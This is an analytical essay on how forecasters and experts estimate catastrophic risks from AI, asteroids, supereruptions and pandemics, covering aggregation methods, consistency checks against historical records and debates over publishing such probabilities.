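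Clancy thinks the worried people are more likely to be wrong. Someone who is too pessimistic about catastrophes might well choose to study them and become an expert, but excessive optimism doesn't obviously lead people to enter forecasting tournaments, let alone win them. Superforecasters also get regular feedback on their mistakes. These arguments are sensible, but feedback on elections and oil prices may not correct someone's views on the end of civilisation.

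He also cites a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently one happened. If the expected number had really been 2.75, there would still have been about a 24% chance of one attack or none, assuming the attacks were independent. The result is consistent with a pessimistic bias but is far too weak to establish one.

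### Comparing each person's answers

A person's general gloominess matters less if you compare that person's own answers with one another. Suppose someone would estimate the risk from AI at a and the risk from everything else at n, but exaggerates all catastrophes by a factor of b. For small probabilities, which roughly add up, AI's share of that person's total risk is

ba / (ba + bn) = a / (a + n)

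The b cancels out, so someone who reports 10% for AI and 20% for the total gives AI the same share, 50%, as someone who reports 0.1% and 0.2%.

Suppose the five experts put the total risk from all causes at 0.02%, 0.2%, 2%, 15% and 40%. Their probabilities for AI differ by a factor of 3,000, but the shares of the total they attribute to AI differ by a factor of only 1.5. The share is 50% for the first three experts, 67% for the fourth and 75% for the fifth, so the median is 50%.

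Organisers have to calculate AI's share of total risk separately for each expert. Dividing the mean AI risk by the mean total risk gives 72% in this example, because the two most worried experts account for 96% of the summed total and also give AI the largest shares. In the tournament's figures for extinction, AI's share depends heavily on which average is used. It is 73% if you divide Grilo's arithmetic means, 45% with the medians and 40% with the geometric means.

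In the ninth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the share of the total risk of catastrophe that each respondent attributed to AI. The median expert's share was 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. By that estimate, AI is about twice as dangerous as everything else combined in the rapid scenario, and less than half as dangerous in the slow one.

These shares fit the panel's absolute estimates fairly well. With rapid progress, the median risks by 2100 were 10% for AI and 15% for all causes, which leaves about 5% for everything else. With slow progress, the median for AI was 2%. If that is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves about 4.7% for everything else. The experts apparently think that faster AI progress adds much more risk from AI but hardly changes the risk from other causes. These calculations are approximate, since the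 expert with the median share may not be the expert with the median risk.

The cancellation fails if people exaggerate AI in particular. If they inflate their AI estimates by a further factor of c, AI's share becomes

ca / (ca + n)

and c doesn't cancel. If LEAP's experts overestimate the risk from AI alone by a factor of five, the correct share under rapid progress is 29%, not 67%. If they underestimate it by a factor of five, the correct share is 91%. The share can't show which is true, and differences in how people classify an AI-assisted pandemic would change it in the same way.

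It also fails if people avoid small numbers. Someone who believes AI is 1,000 times as dangerous as asteroids, but never writes anything below 1%, might put both at 1%. This habit inflates the asteroid estimate much more than the AI one, so comparing the two answers doesn't remove the error.

There are some signs that views about AI reflect more than general pessimism. In the tournament, the 95th percentile of the non-zero estimates of extinction by AI was 489,000 times the 5th percentile, compared with 66,500 times for natural causes. Clancy's factor of 14 isn't directly comparable, because it concerns catastrophe and compares groups, but it is far too small to account for the spread in the AI estimates. If the most worried participants do have a bias specific to AI, it may not affect the questions that organisers can check soon, since Karger and colleagues found that these participants'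 forecasts were extreme only for the long run.

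## Setting the estimates side by side and checking them

Once a panel has a figure for AI, organisers can put it in a table beside the figures for natural hazards. The table below covers the 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100, to match the forecasts from the 2022 tournament. Each row lists the probability of an event separately from the probability that the event becomes a catastrophe.

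| Event | Event probability | Consequence probability | Range for catastrophe | Kind of evidence | What would change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid over 1 km | 0.0007% to 0.0016% | **No reliable figure** | 0 to 0.0016% | Catalogue and orbits for the impact, judgement for the deaths | Finding the last large asteroids |
| Supereruption | 0.46% | **No reliable figure** | 0 to 1.5% | Dated deposits for the eruption, judgement for the deaths | More deposits, or better studies of harvests after severe cooling |
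| Natural pandemic at least as intense as 1918 | 18% | **No reliable figure** | 0.85% to 4% | Death records since 1600, extended well beyond the data | A change in how often diseases emerge or how well medicine copes |
| AI, by any route | **No figure** | **No figure** | 2% to 12% | Forecasters' opinions | An agreed definition of the event, or serious incidents to count |

The event probabilities come from return periods of 17,000 years for supereruptions and 400 years for pandemics. The asteroid figure covers only objects astronomers have not yet found. For pandemics, extending the historical curve gives a consequence probability of about 21%, but the curve must bend downwards somewhere, so the true figure may be lower. Experts could fill in the cells for the three natural hazards if someone asked them about harvests, trade and medical care after each event. The AI cells are harder to fill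 in because people would first have to agree on what the event is.

The ranges also come from different methods. For asteroids and supereruptions, the upper end is the risk if every event became a catastrophe, and the supereruption figure also uses the shortest plausible return period. For pandemics, the lower end is the median from the tournament's specialists in biological risk, and the upper end comes from the extended curve. For AI, both ends are medians from the tournament, 2.13% from superforecasters and 12% from AI specialists. Individual answers varied far more than these medians. Hadshar reports that the five AI specialists who best predicted other people's forecasts had a median of only 3%, so a different choice of specialists could narrow the AI range to less than one percentage point.

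Engineered pandemics need a row of their own, but the tournament didn't separate those that depend on AI from the rest.

### Checking against the record

The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from "non-anthropogenic" causes, meaning ones that people don't set off, at 0.05% by 2100. The chance of a supereruption alone is about nine times as high. The two figures are compatible if most supereruptions would kill less than a tenth of humanity. Dividing one by the other gives the highest consequence probability that the panel's answer allows:

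0.05% / 0.46% = 11%

The true figure must be lower, because this calculation attributes the whole 0.05% to supereruptions and none of it to asteroids or smaller eruptions. There is about a 6% chance of an eruption of at least magnitude 7, the size of Tambora in 1815, by 2100. If 1 in 200 such eruptions killed a tenth of humanity, they would account for 0.03% of the 0.05%, and the chance that a supereruption would kill that many people would drop to about 4%.

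The question left out natural pandemics, and Grilo quotes a footnote from the tournament's report confirming that the rules "explicitly exclude non-anthropogenic pathogens". Including them would have made the comparison unfair, because people don't deliberately set off natural pandemics either. The forecasts fit the exclusion, since the superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, 20 times their figure for the other natural causes.

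A consequence probability of 11% or less is defensible. People lived through the most recent supereruption, at Taupō in New Zealand about 26,000 years ago. Willis and colleagues write that scientists could predict a supereruption weeks or years ahead, and that the harm would depend on its latitude and how much sulphur it released. An eruption at a favourable latitude that released little sulphur might devastate one region without harming most of the world's harvests. But Willis and colleagues also call the atmospheric effects potentially catastrophic for the climate.

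More worryingly, some forecasters may never have looked up the eruption rate. Someone who writes 0.05% because it feels small enough has not formed a view about harvests. Organisers could check by showing each forecaster the implied 11% and asking whether they accept it. They should also show how that figure changes with the return period. The implied limit is about 3% at 5,200 years, the short end of the 95% interval, and 31% at 48,000 years.

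An answer of 5% would have been much harder to defend, because it would have required most eruptions of Tambora's size to kill a tenth of humanity. Tambora itself killed a smaller share.

Extinction estimates face a stricter test. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping it out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be

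exp(−200,000/14,000) = about 1 in 1.6 million

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000, and probably lower than 1 in 87,000. The superforecasters' median for extinction by natural causes other than disease is 0.0043% by 2100, or about 1 in 1.8 million per year, which is well below both limits. The arithmetic mean of all the participants' non-zero answers, which Grilo calculates as 0.0084% per year, or about 1 in 12,000, is above both. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be about 1 in 20 million. This is another reason to avoid the arithmetic mean for natural hazards.

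Pandemic forecasts can also be checked against the historical record. The tournament asked for the probability that by 2100 a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that participants most often cited a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% per year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance over that time. The median forecasts were much lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biorisk specialists.

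Most forecasters cited antibiotics, vaccines and better surveillance to justify the reduction. One team added that many of the worst epidemics occurred when an existing disease reached people who had never been exposed to it, as smallpox did in the Americas, whereas a comparable disaster now would require a new pathogen. Others thought that travel and ageing populations could raise the risk. These are sensible reasons to depart from the record, but they don't show whether the reduction should be twofold or sixfold.

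The superforecasters' answers fit together less well. Their 1% for a pandemic that kills 10% of humanity is 28% of their 3.63% for one that kills 1%. On the historical curve, a tenfold increase in intensity cuts the frequency to about 20%, and to less than that once the curve bends. So either their 1% is a little high or their 3.63% is a little low. The specialists' ratio is about 10%, but only seven of them completed the post-tournament survey. That survey covered the 10% death threshold without any discussion, to avoid spreading dangerous ideas, whereas participants had debated the 1% threshold for months. The mismatch may therefore exist because they answered one question more carefully than the other.

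### Checking against the total

Readers can also add up the superforecasters' medians for the individual hazards and compare the sum with their separate answer for all causes:

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
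| **Sum** | **7.98%** | **0.47%** |
| **Any cause, asked separately** | **9.05%** | **1%** |

For catastrophe, the separate estimates add up to 88% of the total estimate. That leaves about one percentage point for climate change, unlisted dangers and combinations of smaller disasters, which seems reasonable. The estimates probably also overlap, because an AI system might start a nuclear war, and counting that war under both risks makes the sum too high.

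For extinction, the listed risks add up to less than half the total. The gap of 0.53 percentage points is larger than the risk the superforecasters assigned to AI. They may have thought unknown dangers were that likely, or many of them may have written 1% because it was the smallest round number that seemed reasonable. AI makes up 81% of the listed extinction risk but only 38% of the total.

The median estimates for individual hazards may not add up to the median estimate for the total, even when every forecaster is consistent. If three people each give a different hazard a 9% chance and the other two hazards no chance, every hazard has a median of zero and the total has a median of 9%. Organisers should therefore check each person's own answers. A person's total should be at least as large as their highest figure for any single hazard, and no larger than the sum of their figures for all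 the hazards, including "anything else".

The experts' figures, by contrast, add up to more than their total. The medians from specialists in AI, nuclear war and biological risk sum to about 24%, before counting asteroids and eruptions, while the experts as a whole gave 20% for all causes. This can happen without any expert making a mistake, because the 20% comes from all the experts, including people who think other specialists exaggerate. Adding up specialists' figures in a table like this would therefore overstate the whole panel's estimate.

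Readers can also check whether estimates for a single hazard fit with estimates for the routes to it. Williams reports that the median specialist in biological risk expected that by 2050 neither governments nor other groups would carry out a biological weapons attack that killed more than 100,000 people. Yet the specialists' median probability that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 3%. The answers could be consistent if the danger comes mostly after 2050, or from accidents. Williams suggests that the specialists may have had in mind routes the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. They may also never have compared the two sets of answers.

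### Checking over time

Converting the tournament's medians for catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 gives these rates per year:

| Cause and group | 2023 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes except disease, superforecasters | 0.0003% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
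| AI, AI specialists | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Any cause, superforecasters | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.11% |

The first row looks wrong because the danger from asteroids and volcanoes doesn't double in 2031. The implied limit on the consequence probability of a supereruption also rises, from under 6% for the period to 2030 to 11% for the period to 2100. The lower near-term estimates are partly defensible. If a supereruption usually gives years of warning and no volcano is showing the signs, the risk over the next few years is lower than the long-run average. Astronomers can also rule out near-term impacts by the asteroids they already track. But forecasters may simply have lowered their estimates for 2030 by more than the shorter period justified.

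A changing rate is much easier to believe for AI, because the technology is changing. Like the superforecasters' rate, the AI specialists' rises and then falls, but at a higher level. But both groups made these forecasts in 2022, and AI has since advanced faster than either expected. Someone who agreed with the superforecasters about how dangerous AI is but not about the timing should move much of that risk to earlier dates.

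If AI progress is rapid, the LEAP panel's 2026 medians imply a risk of roughly 0.2% per year until 2050, starting immediately, and about half that for the rest of the century.

The superforecasters' total is also consistent with its parts in how it changes over time. Between the first two periods, their rate for all causes rises by about 0.047 percentage points and their AI rate by 0.035, so the higher AI rate accounts for about three quarters of the increase.

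The ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk also changes with the forecast date. Dividing the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI by their median for AI catastrophe gives 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. They seem to have believed that later AI systems would be more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that such a catastrophe would be much more likely to end in extinction. For the AI specialists, the ratio was already 22% by 2050. A table with only the 2100 figures would not show this disagreement, because the two groups' ratios nearly converge by then.

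### A list with labels

Samotsvety's 2024 list ranks hazards by the chance that they will directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. It labels each figure as either the "best model" or a "forecaster aggregate", which is the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds. These are some of the entries:

| Hazard | Probability | Range | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% | Forecaster aggregate |
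| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% | Forecaster aggregate |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% | Forecaster aggregate |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2% to 2% | Best model |
| Solar storm | 0.2% | 0.00066% to 0.71% | Best model |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | None given | Best model |

The main benefit of a model is that readers can find and correct its mistakes, which they can't do when a forecaster gives only a number. For asteroids, Samotsvety assumed that a 100-metre object hits Earth every 1,000 years, has a 3% chance of hitting a densely populated area and has a 66% chance of being deflected first. These assumptions produce half of the 0.02% total. But the asteroid counts described earlier imply that objects over 140 metres hit about every 20,000 years, and interpolating between the sizes suggests roughly 9,000 years for a 100-metre object. Using that interval would cut the total to about 0.011%.

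The forecasters' "best model" estimates still relied on judgement. For volcanoes, they first estimated a 1.5% to 5% chance per decade by deciding how many eruptions in the last 2,000 years would kill a million people today. A second estimate, based on how often eruptions of different sizes occur, was only 0.094% to 0.48%. They settled on 0.2% to 2%, which they describe as a judgement call. The range for solar storms is so wide mainly because they didn't know whether a great storm would have a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in 10 chance of killing a million people. The same uncertainty about consequences affects the rows for supereruptions and asteroids.

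An aggregate can also have a model inside it. One forecaster gave AI more capable than people a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. If it arrived, this forecaster thought there was a 70% chance that AI would kill a million people, and otherwise a 20% chance. That works out as

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

which matches the highest answer on the panel. Another forecaster wrote of oscillating "between 0.2% and 20%". Both contributed to the same 10%, so the label conceals a large difference in how they reached their answers. It would help to label each person's reasoning as well as the combined figure.

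The ranges need labels even more than the probabilities do. For an aggregate, the range runs from the lowest answer to the highest, while for a model it may be a 90% interval. The range for biological weapons is narrow because only three people answered and they happened to agree. A reader could wrongly conclude from it that the risk of biological attack is better understood than the risk from volcanoes.

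The categories also overlap, so the entries can't be added together. For example, a biological weapon invented by AI and used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war. One forecaster included wars fought with AI in the AI figure, and another was unsure whether to. The threshold of a million deaths also moves ordinary pandemics and wars up the ranking.

### Whether to publish probabilities at all

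RAND's 2024 assessment covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes, but doesn't rank them by probability, for two reasons. Evidence is sparse for many of these risks, and Willis and colleagues expect even structured elicitation to fall short for very new or poorly understood ones. They would have little confidence in such estimates from any source for the foreseeable future. They also argue that the risks come from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

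They put the return period of a supereruption at about 15,000 years and that of a 3-kilometre asteroid impact at about 10 million years. They report published estimates for nuclear war this century that range from negligible to over 80%, without choosing one. They give no number for AI and call the likelihood of catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

Willis and colleagues ask the same questions about every hazard instead of ranking them: what could set it off, what harm it could do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. They then chart the hazards by geographic extent and quality of evidence. Large asteroids and AI beyond human control are both rated as global hazards, but asteroids are well understood and AI is poorly understood. The chart is useful for deciding what to research but less useful for deciding how much to spend, because a well-understood hazard may be very unlikely.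 Willis and colleagues also warn readers not to treat low confidence as low probability, which is an easy mistake when no number is given.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes using more than one number to estimate the risk. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes two measures, Belief and Plausibility, from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

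Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides definitely have no star. If you assumed that the hidden sides were like the visible ones, you would give a probability of 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows how much you don't know, which the single figure of 1/3 leaves out.

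The same idea applies to the empty cells in the first table. There is a 99.54% chance of no supereruption by 2100, and nobody knows what would follow one. If we treat the consequence as completely unknown, the Belief in a catastrophe from a supereruption is 0 and the Plausibility is 0.46%. This range is fairly informative even though the consequence is unknown. For AI, both cells are empty, so the Belief is 0 and the Plausibility is 100%, which gives an official no information. Narrowing that range requires counting experts' opinions as evidence, which brings back the earlier difficulties.

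Lohn shows how two opinions would combine. Expert A is 15% certain that there will be a catastrophe, and expert B is 20% certain. If neither has any evidence against it, the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance. The chance that neither expert's evidence is reliable is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so the combined Belief is 0.32 and the Plausibility is 1.

If both experts instead mean they are 85% and 80% certain there will be no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. They conflict on the remaining 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief in catastrophe of 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

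The same two opening statements can therefore produce a Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on what the experts meant by the rest, which is a strong reason to ask them. The combined numbers should also be treated with caution because they depend on the choice of rule. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but most AI experts have read the same arguments. Lohn suggests using logarithmic pooling instead when experts are interpreting the same evidence, and acknowledges that the various rules can give strange results.

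Answers to the two extra questions could still explain some disagreements. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the worried group initially put the chance of existential catastrophe at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics had strong evidence against catastrophe and the worried group had almost none either way. The groups would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe. Nobody asked them the extra questions, so we don't know whether this is true of them.

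Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020, reprinted in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk*, 2024) instead compared ten methods of estimating the probability of existential hazards, from individual opinion to detailed modelling. They graded each method on its rigour, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources can use it, and how useful it is for communication and policy. They found no single best method, but complained that people who study existential risk often repeat figures from poor applications of a method when better ones exist.

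Baum replied the same year in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*. He examined the same ten methods and found that the easier ones generally give worse estimates. This fits the first table, where the asteroid estimate relies on decades of telescope surveys and the AI estimate on questionnaires. More work won't improve every estimate equally, though, because another decade of questionnaires would not produce a record of AI catastrophes.

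Baum also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability, and that analysts should start from the decision. A government considering a large food reserve, for example, needs to know whether the combined risk to harvests from eruptions and asteroids justifies the cost, not which threat is likelier. A rough lower bound on the combined risk might be enough to decide.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute argues for publishing numbers. He says people who debate policy on these risks already assume the risks are large enough to matter, but rarely state the estimate they are starting from. Officials still set priorities when no probabilities are published, but others can't see the estimates behind those priorities.

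The tournament's participants considered more than probability when they set priorities. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share in every case but one: superforecasters surveyed after the tournament gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear war. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. They may have favoured AI in the other cases because they thought it was short of money at the time. Since they also published their probabilities, readers can tell that they didn't favour AI for being the likeliest catastrophe.

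Karger compares these forecasts to the surveys of professional forecasters that economists have used since the 1960s to track inflation expectations. A regular survey of catastrophic risks could likewise show how opinion changes. But economists can check old inflation forecasts against figures that come out every month.
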